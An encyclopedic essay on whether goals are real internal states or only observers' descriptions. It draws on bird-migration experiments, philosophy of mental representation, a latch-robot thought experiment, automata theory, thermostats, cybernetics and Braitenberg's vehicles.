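# Are goals real internal states of animals and agents, or only an observer's description?

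## What a goal is, and what is in dispute

A goal is an outcome towards which behaviour is directed. Biologists, psychologists and AI researchers all explain behaviour by naming goals: the salmon swims upstream to reach the stream where it hatched, the rat presses a lever to get food, the chess program gives up a knight to win. Hardly anyone denies that such explanations are useful, but there is dispute over what, if anything, makes them true. One view is that something inside the animal or machine represents the outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Another is that the goal is only a description that suits the observer. If goals are internal states, they can cause an animal's movements, which an observer's description cannot do. The dispute also matters for ethics, because on some views a being has interests in virtue of having desires, and a creature whose desires existed only in our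 descriptions of it would have no interests.

### Three things to mean by a swallow's goal

A barn swallow hatches in an English barn in early summer and in autumn flies to southern Africa. Someone who says that its goal is to reach warmer country could mean any of three things:

1. Flying south has an evolved function: it helped the bird's ancestors to survive and breed.
2. The flight reliably ends in a certain region, in spite of headwinds and detours.
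3. Something in the bird represents the destination, and the bird flies as it does partly because of that.

Each sense of "goal" has its own literature. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the endpoint sense in a mid-twentieth-century debate about the apparent purposefulness of living things, which counted even an embryo's development as goal-directed. Researchers who study animal minds use "goal" to mean a representation. Evolutionary biologists often treat a behaviour's function as if it were the animal's own aim, and write that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for that to be literally true, and the biologists mostly don't mean it literally. These different senses make it easy for researchers to talk past one another. For example, an insect flying towards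 a light is a standard case of goal-directed behaviour in the endpoint debate, but of mere instinct in the debate about animal minds.

An animal can reach a place without representing it, and the classic evidence is an experiment on starlings. Between 1948 and 1957 the Dutch biologist A. C. Perdeck caught migrating starlings on the Dutch coast, both adults and young birds on their first migration, flew 11,247 of them to Switzerland and released them there. Ring recoveries showed that the adults at first kept on southwest but by winter had turned northwest, towards the region where they had presumably spent the winter before. The young birds kept flying southwest and missed their population's wintering grounds. The same southwesterly flight would have taken them to the right place if Perdeck had not moved them.

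*Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* (Pot, Visser and colleagues, 2024) used ring recoveries that Perdeck never had to test whether the young starlings had simply joined local flocks, as sociable birds might. Swiss starlings flew on a more southerly course than the displaced young birds, and some crossed to North Africa, which none of the displaced young birds did. Releasing the young birds together with adults also made no detectable difference. The evidence that adults changed course comes from few birds (a dozen winter recoveries from Switzerland and five from a similar experiment in Spain), but white-crowned sparrows that were moved 3,700 km across the United States showed the same difference between adults and young.

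So a young starling seems to reach its winter quarters without anything in it that represents them. The usual explanation for lone first-time migrants is a "clock-and-compass" programme, in which the bird leaves at a certain age, flies in one inherited direction for a set number of days, and then perhaps flies in another for a further set number. It is less clear than it used to be that this is enough for every species. In *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, Chernetsov and Utvenko (2025) review evidence that it is not. Young cuckoos moved 1,800 km east of their route appear to have found their way back to it, and young thrush nightingales kept in Sweden put on extra fat when exposed to the magnetic field of northern Egypt, the last stop before the Sahara. Northern wheatears in a similar experiment put on less, so the evidence is mixed. Chernetsov and Utvenko suspect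 that young migrants use a set of inherited beacons along the way. Even that would not mean they represent their destination, because a bird might register that it had reached the edge of the desert without representing the country on the far side.

We can therefore say fairly safely that a swallow's first flight south has an evolved function and a reliable endpoint. Whether the bird internally represents that endpoint is an open question, and observing more arrivals won't answer it.

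### Function is not goal

The function of a behaviour depends on its history. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this function biological purpose and defines it as whatever good effects the behaviour had often enough in the past to help explain why the species still has the mechanism that produces it. In Millikan's example, a mouse running from a cat is also running towards a broom and towards London, but only getting away from predators helped earlier mice to survive, so only that is the purpose of the running. The mouse doesn't need to have any thought of safety, just as an animal can blink to keep sand out of its eye without having that purpose in mind.

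In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function, using an example that Okasha takes up. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with lamps can show, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators. The example still works, because the animals respond to light, but natural selection favoured the response because of something else that goes along with light.

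Wright thought that a function could also be a further consequence of reaching the goal. Okasha points out that if a behaviour brings about a result, and that result brings about a benefit, then the result was advantageous too, and which effect biologists call the function is partly a matter of convention. So function and goal separate cleanly only when the goal is correlated with the benefit but doesn't cause it, as with light and predators. In this example, "goal" means only a condition that the plankton's movements keep roughly steady. Wright's case separates function from endpoint, but it doesn't address whether anything in a plankter represents a level of light.

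### Fact, bias or heuristic

Whenever the word "goal" is used, Okasha asks whether goals are an objective fact, an anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. The main positions roughly match these answers. Realism is the view that at least some goal attributions are true because of what is inside the system. Instrumentalism treats goals as tools for prediction, which need not describe any internal state; Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known related view. Projectivism is the view that people read goals into nature out of a habit of mind. The ethologist David McFarland held an extreme version of it, believing that even human beings are deluded in thinking that they act for goals.

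The fit is loose because projectivism is about where goal talk comes from, while instrumentalism is about what it is useful for. A person can consistently hold both, and Okasha counts as projectivist the view that goal attributions are not literally true but are worth keeping for the research they prompt.

The answer can differ from one sense of "goal" to another, as it does for Okasha. Okasha is sceptical about the endpoint sense, doubting that a tadpole's growth and a salmon's homing have much in common beyond the impression they make on us, but is cautiously realist about the minds of some animal species. Okasha treats evolutionary talk of what organisms want as a heuristic that works only when an animal's traits all serve its own reproduction. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke, for example, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may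 swallow it and so let the parasite complete its life cycle. Asking what the ant is trying to achieve will not help a biologist understand the climb, because the climb serves the fluke's reproduction rather than the ant's.

A realist could try to define goals through behaviour alone, as feedback accounts do, without referring to inner states. Okasha objects that behaviour leaves the goal badly underdetermined. A salmon may be making for a stream that has since dried up. It has a goal if any fish does, yet the endpoint it would have to reach no longer exists. Okasha concludes that the realist's most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. This account may not cover everything that earlier writers called goal-directed. For a tadpole's development to count, its genes would have to represent the adult frog, which is a much more contentious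 idea than a representation in a brain.

### What it takes to represent something

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Shea (2018) describes mental representations as "physical things with meaning". Ink on paper can have meaning, and so can a pattern of firing in a group of brain cells. A representation's content is what it is about. A key feature of representations is that they can be wrong. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, fire according to where the rat is, and the rat's brain uses their activity to work out a route to food. If the cells fire as though the rat were somewhere else, it will set off in the wrong direction and miss the food. Shea regards explaining success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation as a central use of the concept.

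Whether the cells' firing is accurate depends on where the rat is standing, which seems to make no difference to how one cell's firing sets off another's. So content cannot be an additional cause inside the mechanism. On Shea's account, roughly, the firing usually occurs when the rat is at a certain place, this correlation is why using the firing gets rats to food, and such successes are why the brain came to work this way. In that sense, the firing plays its role because of what it represents. Correlation alone would not be enough to give a brain state content, because any brain state correlates with many things, including the activity of neighbouring cells. Shea acknowledges that there is no agreed theory of how content arises.

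None of this requires consciousness. People walking down a busy street constantly adjust their gait to avoid collisions, and Shea counts the processing behind this as representational although they are unaware of most of it. Shea, Millikan and most scientists who study animals think language isn't needed either, though the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language could have no beliefs or desires. Millikan warns against translating simple representations into English. A frog has cells that fire when a fly-like shadow crosses its eye. The firing could be translated as "there's a fly here now" or "snap here now", but both sentences belong to a language in which people can also deny things and refer to particular past days, and the firing isn't part of any such system.

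The two glosses on the frog correspond to two kinds of representation, descriptive and directive, and the difference matters for goals. A descriptive representation, such as a belief, is correct if things are as it represents them, while a directive representation, such as a desire, is satisfied if things come to be as it represents them. In simple systems one signal can be both. The angle of a honeybee's dance varies with the direction of nectar and with the direction in which the watching bees fly off, and Millikan sees no point in asking which of the two it is about. In people the two kinds have separated, so knowing that the bakery is open does not move someone to go there if they do not want bread.

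A goal representation is a directive internal state, meaning that it stands for an outcome and the system uses it to bring that outcome about. Goals are therefore harder to find than perceptions, because the same cells might serve in either role. Shea imagines a rat with a cell for a certain place that is active at one moment because the rat is there, and at another because the rat is to go there next.

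### Earning the name

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey objects to the habit of calling any internal cause a representation. His Job Description Challenge is to say what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation there, before asking what it represents. Ramsey argues that responding reliably to something is not enough. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody supposes that it represents them. Some philosophers find this argument hasty and would count a reliable detector as a representation if it is part of a cognitive system.

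Ramsey's examples were nearly all descriptive. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, applies the same demand to directive states, which shape what a system does. Ward proposes that such a state is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. Ward denies that a nerve cell in the spinal cord represents a command when it fires and a muscle contracts. On this view, the firing merely triggers the contraction, and saying that it represents something adds nothing to the causal explanation. By contrast, a state in the premotor cortex, a brain area that prepares movements, can lead a monkey to grasp an object through different finger movements, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the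 shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. In these cases it helps to say what the state is for, because the outcome is the one thing the different behaviours have in common.

This test is strict, and Ward accepts that many of the commands and goals that neuroscientists report would fail it. Shea is more permissive. Shea objects that under a related requirement from the philosopher Carolyn Price, the motor programs behind particular movements would have no content, which would leave the explanation of what animals do incomplete.

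Ward takes most trouble over how to count behaviours. A heart can beat at 80 or at 90 beats a minute. If those are two behaviours, the heart has two ways of moving blood and counts as a representer after all. Ward considers letting the purposes of the explanation settle what counts as a different behaviour, but then whether a state is a representation depends partly on what the researchers are asking. An instrumentalist could accept that, and could take Ramsey's challenge to be only about when it is useful to regard a state as a representation. A realist would do better with Ward's other suggestion, that two behaviours differ when the part of the system that receives the state treats them differently. Ward leaves this suggestion unfinished, without saying what treating them differently means.

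## The argument that switching needs an internal goal state

One argument for internal goals starts from something anyone can observe and does not depend on a theory of representation. An animal does one thing for a while and then another, although nothing around it has changed. The argument has five steps:

1. An organism meets the same surroundings with different behaviour at different times.
2. Each of these behaviours is coherent and lasts for a while.
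3. So the organism's present input does not fix what it does.
4. So something inside the organism helps to fix it.
5. So the organism holds an internal state related to a goal.

The argument seems to have no canonical statement, but several authors come close to it. In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Hommel (2021) asks what evidence there is that people act on internal goals. People anticipate the results of their actions and react to their mistakes, but Hommel thinks a system driven entirely by stimuli could do both. It could not, however, "behave differently in the same situational context", as people do when they eat more because they are hungry, or seek company one day and solitude the next. *Habituation, sensitization, and Pavlovian conditioning* makes the converse point about animals: motivation keeps their behaviour coherent and goal-directed while the input fluctuates. In both cases,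 changes in behaviour do not match changes in input, which is what step 3 requires.

The philosopher Keijzer (1998), in *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, sets out similar reasoning in order to argue against it. Some behaviour, such as the yearly migration of the knot, a wading bird, to the Arctic, continues for long periods with too little guidance from the nearby environment to explain it. According to Keijzer, this is why cognitive scientists posit representations of future states.

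### Twenty choices and a latch

In a simplified example, an experimenter offers an animal the same food and the same water 20 times, and it takes water the first 10 times and food the next 10. A reactive system's action depends only on its present input, so a deterministic one would have made the same choice every time. A reactive system could produce this record only if it chose at random.

If each choice were an independent toss of a fair coin, each of the 19 transitions from one choice to the next would have an even chance of being a switch. That gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, equally likely patterns of switching and staying. One of them has no switches and 19 have exactly one, so the probability of at most one switch is

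$$\frac{1+19}{2^{19}}=\frac{20}{524{,}288}\approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 26,000. A biased coin does no better. As long as the choices are independent and the bias stays the same, every order of ten waters and ten foods is equally likely. There are 184,756 such orders, and only two of them have a single switch. So something almost certainly carried over from one trial to the next, which means that a memory of some kind was at work.

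However, the memory can be as small as a latch, an electronic circuit that holds a 0 or a 1 until something flips it. A robot could go to the left-hand bowl while its latch is at 0 and to the right-hand bowl while it is at 1, with water placed on the left and food on the right. If the latch starts at 0 and a stray pulse flips it after the tenth trial, the robot's record will be identical to the animal's. This would not take much luck, because a latch with a 1 in 20 chance of flipping between trials will switch at most once in about three-quarters of 20-trial runs.

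This latch holds one bit and contains no information about water. The robot cannot detect water, and it would behave the same way if both bowls were full of sand. Yet it behaves differently in the same surroundings, each behaviour lasts, and something inside it determines which one occurs. The robot therefore satisfies the argument as far as step 4. If a thirsty animal has a goal and the robot does not, the difference must lie in something the record of choices leaves out.

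### Where the memory is

Even step 4 can fail, because the memory may not be inside the animal. The animal may leave its scent on the water bowl, and the scent may draw it back. Or it may still be standing beside the water when the next trial begins, and take whatever is nearest. In both cases the input changed between trials and the experimenter didn't notice. An experimenter can prevent this by cleaning the bowls and returning the animal to the same starting place before each trial.

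The memory may also be in the body rather than the brain. Kanwal, Coddington and colleagues (2021), in *Internal State*, define an animal's internal state as a set of communication loops within and between body and brain, including hormones, the gut and the immune system. A hormone in the blood is inside the animal and can make it respond differently to the same bowl of water, so a memory in the body satisfies step 4. But it may give little support to step 5, because a full stomach also changes what an animal does next, and few people would call it a goal.

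A more radical possibility is that behaviour comes from the nervous system, the body and the surroundings acting on one another, with no part that specifies what to do. Keijzer describes robots that work this way, but they do only fairly simple things and need surroundings that supply enough context. Keijzer accepts that long-range behaviour is the hard case and takes the development of an embryo as a model for it. On this view, processes on many scales, from nerve cells to the movements of a whole animal through its environment, could together produce an orderly result without representing it. This outline doesn't explain in detail how a knot migrates to the Arctic. Keijzer also allows that, on a large enough scale, parts of the account could be interpreted as representations.

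A pattern in behaviour need not have a matching part inside the system. Faith's *In Defence of Functional Analysis* borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer slows down disastrously whenever more than about 35 people are using it. The computer slows down because it is spending nearly all its time swapping between users. It has no component that counts the users and cuts the speed, though an observer might suspect one. Similarly, an animal might switch from water to food without having any part whose job is to choose between them. Faith argues that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions and that we have to examine the mechanism.

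But Faith also gives a reason to expect matching parts in living things. The computer's slowdown was an accident, whereas evolution and learning favour mechanisms that cope with new cases. A mechanism with one part that responds to what all the cases have in common will usually cope better than a set of unrelated tricks. That makes an internal state with a definite job more likely in an animal than in Hofstadter's computer, though it doesn't show what the job is.

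### States that are not about outcomes

An internal state can alter behaviour for hours without being about any outcome. Tiredness is an everyday example, and *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* describes two lasting states in roundworms that differ in how often the worm turns. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives the example of sea slugs, which eat almost anything. They would eat their own eggs if they did not release a hormone during egg-laying that inhibits eating. Nothing in the slug needs to represent eating the eggs as bad for the hormone to have this effect, though it would be natural to say that the slug is trying to protect them.

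Spurrett also notes that many animals seem to switch between modes, such as defending a territory or competing for mates, in which only some of their behaviours are available. An animal in such a mode may look single-minded only because it has fewer options.

Even where some outcome is involved, an observer can easily pick the wrong one. In experiments reported in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, some fruit flies crossed an electric shock zone at intermediate intensities even though they had eaten and had no food cues to follow. An observer would probably have guessed that they were hungry. The study suggests that a drive to explore may be one cause, and that several internal states may interact. If so, the crossing may not come from a single state or concern a single outcome.

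### When a state concerns an outcome without representing it

Thirst, unlike tiredness, is clearly related to a particular outcome, but philosophers disagree about whether it represents that outcome. In Kim Sterelny's view, a preference represents a change the animal aims to bring about in the outside world, while a drive only helps to regulate the body. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that the distinction is so clear. The male sex drive is as basic as any, yet its target is not just to lower the level of some hormone but to fertilise eggs, which is a change in the outside world.

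Papineau, in *Human Minds*, goes further and argues that any drive represents its outcome. A drive's biological purpose is to make the animal do things that lead to a specific result, such as getting food or water, and Papineau thinks this is enough to make the drive about that result. On this view, even a hungry fish represents food, and whenever a drive causes the switching, the switching argument supports the strong conclusion that the animal represents its goal.

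The drawback is that the content then depends on history. If a one-bit latch had evolved in some animal because it got the animal's ancestors to water, Papineau's account seems to imply that the latch would represent water, even if it were physically identical to the robot's. Anyone who wants to keep a behaviour's function separate from the animal's goal, as Okasha and Millikan do, has reason to ask for more than a latch with the right history.

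Spurrett describes something between a bare drive and a represented goal. An animal might represent how much each available action is currently worth to it, without representing what the action leads to. When monkeys choose between two eye movements, for example, activity in the brain circuits that produce the movements varies with the reward expected from each. A thirsty animal could therefore place a high value on approaching the left-hand bowl, and drink from it ten times, without any state that represents water.

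### What behaviour can tell us about internal states

Automata theory, the mathematical study of machines that move from state to state as inputs arrive, can establish exactly how much a machine's behaviour reveals about its internal states. Call two histories of input equivalent if the machine would respond identically after either of them, whatever inputs followed. A deterministic machine must be in different states after two histories that are not equivalent, because from the same state it would respond identically to the same later inputs. So the smallest number of states that can produce the machine's behaviour is the number of groups of equivalent histories. By a theorem from the 1950s, if this number is finite, the smallest machine with that behaviour is unique except for the names of its states.

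So if an animal were a deterministic machine, and we knew how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, we could work out how many states it needed and how each led to the next, but not what any of them meant. The latch is the same machine whether we label its two states "seeking water" and "seeking food" or 0 and 1. A bigger machine with redundant states would behave identically.

We can infer much less from twenty choices than from a complete record, and even the number of states depends on what we count as an input. A deterministic machine that receives the same input on every trial needs at least 11 states to take water ten times and then food ten times. It needs a different state for each water trial, because if it repeated one it would loop and never reach the food, and it needs at least one more state for the food. Two states are enough if a pulse from outside can switch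 the machine from one to the other.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a blog post from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses automata to distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, but there is always a deterministic one with the same overall behaviour, so behaviour alone does not show which kind a machine is. Similarly, the post calls a system behaviourally goal-directed if naming a goal helps to predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if naming a goal helps to predict how it works inside. The post conjectures that, under further assumptions, a system that appears to have one of a narrow range of goals will explicitly represent that goal.

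The post's example is a maze-solver, which might use good rules of thumb or search the maze systematically. A commenter objected that these two programs would behave alike only in the mazes that someone had tried. That seems right, and it means that testing a system in more varied situations can rule out some mechanisms, though it does not give the remaining states a meaning. This need not be a problem for a realist, because on an account like Shea's, a state's meaning depends on how it relates to the world and why the system came to use it. The automata result shows that a record of choices leaves those facts open, but there may still be such facts.

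### How much "related to a goal" concedes

Step 5 survives most of these objections only because its claim is so weak. The latch is related to water in the sense that the robot reaches water whenever the latch is at 0. Someone who thought that goals exist only in our descriptions could accept that the robot, or a rat, has an internal state "related to a goal" in this sense. The argument does refute the view that behaviour depends only on present stimuli. That view was worth refuting, since stimulus–response psychologists once openly ridiculed the idea of action driven by goals, but refuting it falls far short of showing that goals are real internal states.

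The phrase "goal representation" can be almost as weak. Hommel uses it without implying that the agent understands the goal or is aware of it, and assumes only the "trivial expectation" that goal-directed behaviour goes with a particular interplay of codes and processes inside the agent. Hommel also warns that the goal we name when explaining someone's behaviour is mainly in our own heads, and that whether anything in the agent corresponds to it is an empirical question. So when a psychologist reports a goal representation, it may not be the kind of state Shea or Ward has in mind.

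*Folk-Psychological Explanations* sets a stricter standard, the unity condition, under which a goal explanation is genuine only if it covers a set of behaviours that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. The latch robot fails this condition because one rule, "go left while the bit is 0, and right while it is 1", accounts for everything it does. An animal that reached water by walking, swimming or digging might pass if those episodes had nothing in common except that the animal took each to be the way to get water.

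### Five tests

More evidence is needed to show that a state related to a goal is a goal representation. The following five tests are this reference's own checklist, though each draws on existing research:

1. The state persists while the input stays constant.
2. It is specific to one outcome.
3. It controls behaviour.
4. It combines with what the system knows to select new means.
5. It can stand for an outcome that is absent.

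Requiring persistence rules out cases in which the surroundings, rather than the animal, store the information. To test for it, the experimenter has to hold the input steady and find something inside the animal that lasts, which is a standard aim of research on motivation and bodily states. Both thirst and the latch easily pass this test.

Specificity excludes states such as tiredness and general arousal, which change behaviour without concerning any one outcome. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary* describes a similar distinction that psychologists make when they study learning. A signal that an animal associates with one kind of food may have a general effect, invigorating anything the animal has learned to do for food, or it may have an outcome-specific effect, invigorating only the behaviour that earns that particular food.

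Neuroscientists can put a number on specificity. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define it as

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

where *r* is the internal response and *s* is the feature that it may represent. *H(r)*, the entropy of *r*, measures how much the response varies, and *I(s;r)*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one of the two reduces uncertainty about the other. The result lies between 0 and 1. In the 20-choice record, the latch scores a perfect 1 for "water or food", because it is at 0 on every water trial and at 1 on every food trial. But the water was always on the left. If the experimenter swapped the bowls at random, the score for "water or food" would drop to about 0, while the score for "left or right" would stay at 1.

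Pohl and colleagues illustrate the same danger with apples. If the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Their measures are meant mainly for representations of how the world is, and they note that an animal can represent a goal whatever state the world is in. When the formula is applied to goals, *s* has to be the outcome the animal is pursuing. An experimenter usually has to infer that outcome from behaviour, so a high score is only as reliable as that inference.

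A state may also predict behaviour without causing it, and the test of control is meant to exclude such states. Activity in one brain area may merely reflect activity in the area that produces the choice, or may come from a system that monitors what the animal is already doing. Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality" and regard direct intervention as particularly strong evidence. In a 1990 experiment they cite, researchers stimulated cells in monkeys' brains that respond to motion in a certain direction, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. The latch passes this test too, since flipping it by hand sends the robot to the other bowl.

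The latch fails the test of new means, because the robot has no other way of getting water if we block its path to the left-hand bowl. Many drives may fail it too, even if Papineau is right that they represent their outcomes. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. One day a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground. The primate has the information that shaking produces apples and that apples repel predators, but it will not shake the tree, because only hunger makes it shake trees.

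A system passes if it can combine pieces of knowledge like these in pursuit of one outcome. Perceptions that are not tied to a single behaviour help with this. Papineau gives the example of an animal that recognises a fruit tree and shelters under it when hot but climbs it when hungry. Behaving in a new way is not enough to pass. A dog that has learned that a bell comes before food will start going to the feeding place when it hears the bell. Nearly all animals can learn like this, as Papineau points out, and it requires only that an old response becomes attached to a new signal.

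The last test is whether the state can stand for an absent outcome, which excludes a state that only registers something in front of the animal. Okasha's salmon, on its way to a stream that has dried up, would pass if something in it represented the stream. The test comes from philosophical work on representation, where the possibility of being wrong is central. It has to be used together with the tests for specificity and new means. The latch would pass this test alone, because it stays at 0 even when somebody takes the bowls away.

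There is no agreement on which of the tests a state must pass. Ward would insist on something like the fourth, while Shea would accept some states that fail it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose a rival list, based on the view that goals are temporary patterns towards which an animal's activity tends to settle. They require that an action begin in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances or change strategy along the way, and end appropriately, either in success or because the animal gives up. None of the five tests covers how a behaviour ends. The latch robot would also fail the requirement to end appropriately, since it would keep visiting the left-hand bowl long after the water had run out.

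## Thermostats and simple robots: reaching an end without representing it

A thermostat is about the simplest device that people describe as having a goal. They say it is trying to keep the room at 20°C, and it does keep the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. Two thermostats with very different internal mechanisms can do this equally well, and only one of them may seem to represent its goal.

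### Two ways to hold a room at 20°C

The older kind of thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends. Explain that Stuff's *Thermostats* describes the strip as a bridge in the heating circuit. While the room is cool, the strip touches a contact and current flows. As the room warms, the strip bends away and the heating goes off. In a simple design, turning the dial moves the contact, so the strip must bend further before the circuit breaks.

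Newer thermostats store the target temperature as a number. A circuit subtracts the sensor's reading from this number and turns on the heating if the result is positive.

Suppose that the tip of the strip moves a distance *kT* when the temperature is *T*, and that the contact is at distance *c*. The heating is on when *kT* is less than *c*, or in other words when

$$T<\frac{c}{k}$$

The electronic thermostat turns the heating on when *T* is below its stored number, *r*. If *r* equals *c/k*, the two devices switch at the same temperatures, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the room.

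The mechanical and electronic thermostats both have a set point, and in both an adjustable part fixes it. The manufacturer Cadet tells its customers that with a mechanical thermostat "you are not setting an actual temperature". The dial only moves a piece of metal, and the numbers on it match the room because the factory calibrated them. The electronic thermostat's stored number depends on calibration too. With a sensor that read three degrees too high, a stored 20 would hold the room at 17. The mechanical thermostat also has a difference to act on, the gap between strip and contact. This gap is *kT* − *c*, which is proportional to how far the room is above the switching temperature. The circuit responds only to whether there is a gap, just as the electronic thermostat responds only to whether its subtraction comes out positive.

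The stored number still differs from the contact's position because other parts of the device can use it. According to the engineering institute IEEE, some thermostats use predictive models to avoid overshooting. Such a program needs the target in a form it can calculate with, for example to work out how early to start heating. It could not use the position of the contact unless someone added a part to measure it. But if an electronic thermostat only compares its number with a temperature reading, the number does no more for it than the contact does for the old thermostat.

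Thermostats also have a small memory. They usually have a dead band, a range around the set point where they leave the heating as it is. If the heating comes on at 19.5°C and goes off at 20.5°C, then at 20°C it may be either on or off, depending on which it was before. So an internal state makes the thermostat do different things at the same temperature, each for minutes at a time. That satisfies the switching argument as far as step 4. But the state that explains the switching is whether the heating is already on, while the set point, the nearest thing the device has to a goal, stays the same throughout.

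### Purpose as feedback

The idea that machines like these have purposes goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

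Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to classify behaviour by inputs and outputs, ignoring what is inside the object. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock is not purposeful, although people make it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A gun isn't either, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. Negative feedback makes it effective, because the distance by which it is off course controls its steering.

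They also noticed that a machine that corrects its errors too strongly overshoots, corrects again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. When people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand similarly swings more as it nears the mouth. The comparison suggested that the same kind of control operates in machines and people. Explaining purpose through feedback also removed an old worry that purposes would require the future to cause the present, because the torpedo's present error moves the rudder.

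The essay offers support for both views of whether goals are real. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which sounds like an observer's description, and Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the definition is vague. But they also insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who picks up a glass selects the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. The essay's method could not reveal that fact, because it ignores internal structure and would put our two thermostats in the same class.

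### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later proposed that goal-directed systems share two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both properties with the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove more water when the level rises and the muscles release more when it falls. Thermostats also have both properties.

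A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if you push it away. Nagel didn't want to count the marble as goal-directed, because then almost anything that settles into equilibrium would count. Nagel required the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another, as they are in the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, its arms can be wide apart or close together at any engine speed. The marble fails this requirement because its position in the bowl determines the force pushing it back.

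Bedau tries several versions of this condition, and each admits an absurd case. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with the local temperature. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies. Nagel's last version requires the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, as the governor's linkage does. But the balance for the marble in the bowl also depends on structure, because the marble no longer returns if we smash the bowl.

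Another response is to let the observer decide, so that a marble has no goal simply because nobody cares where it comes to rest. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it one. This seems right, but an instrumentalist can appeal to usefulness instead of interest. Saying that the thermostat aims at 20°C lets people predict what it will do without opening the case, whereas saying that the marble seeks the bottom of the bowl adds nothing to what they can predict from gravity. A realist would conclude from the marble that the relevant difference must lie inside the system.

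### Which goal, and what if there is nothing there?

Okasha doubts that behaviour can identify a single goal, even for a system that is clearly goal-directed. A thermostat's goal could be a warm room or a warm sensor, since its behaviour normally fits both. If someone puts a lamp under it, the air around the sensor stays near 20°C while the rest of the room goes cold. This shows that the device regulates the temperature at the sensor, but its owner will say that the lamp has fooled it, which assumes that the goal is a warm room. Similarly, if the thermostat jams and holds the room at 30°C, its persistence and plasticity are now directed at 30°C, so on Nagel's account that has become its goal.

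Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, thinks that critics exaggerate this problem. For blood, the definition of a goal and some elementary physiology are enough to identify 90% water as the goal, so nobody has to stipulate it. This fixes the value once we have decided which quantity to look at, but it doesn't explain why the goal should be that quantity rather than some other effect that comes with it.

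The salmon whose home stream has dried up is a particular problem for feedback accounts. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purposeful behaviour needs "signals from the goal" at some point. A torpedo can receive signals from a ship, but the salmon can't receive any from a stream that no longer exists. The thermostat fits this case better than the torpedo. When the heating comes on, there is no room at 20°C to send a signal, and if the boiler is broken there never will be. The thermostat needs only the present temperature and a part that fixes the target.

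Garson reports that Edward Manier and Fred Adams, who defended feedback accounts, concluded from such failures that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation of the goal state governs it, whether or not the system reaches that state. Garson points out that they then need an account of representation that does not rely on function, because many of these theorists wanted to explain function in terms of goals.

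### Carts and can collectors

Some machines reach their ends without even an adjustable target. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. In one cart, a wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the cart turns left. It heads for the lamp, accelerating as it gets closer. If each wire goes to the motor on the same side instead, the cart turns away from the lamp. With that same wiring, but with light slowing the motors, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes to rest in front of it.

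An observer might well describe the carts as attacking, fearing or loving the lamp. The two carts that approach the lamp can do so from many starting points and will follow it if someone moves it, so they have Nagel's two marks. But their wires carry only the current brightness at each sensor, and if the lamp goes out, no information about it remains in the cart. Braitenberg thought that people who study a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is.

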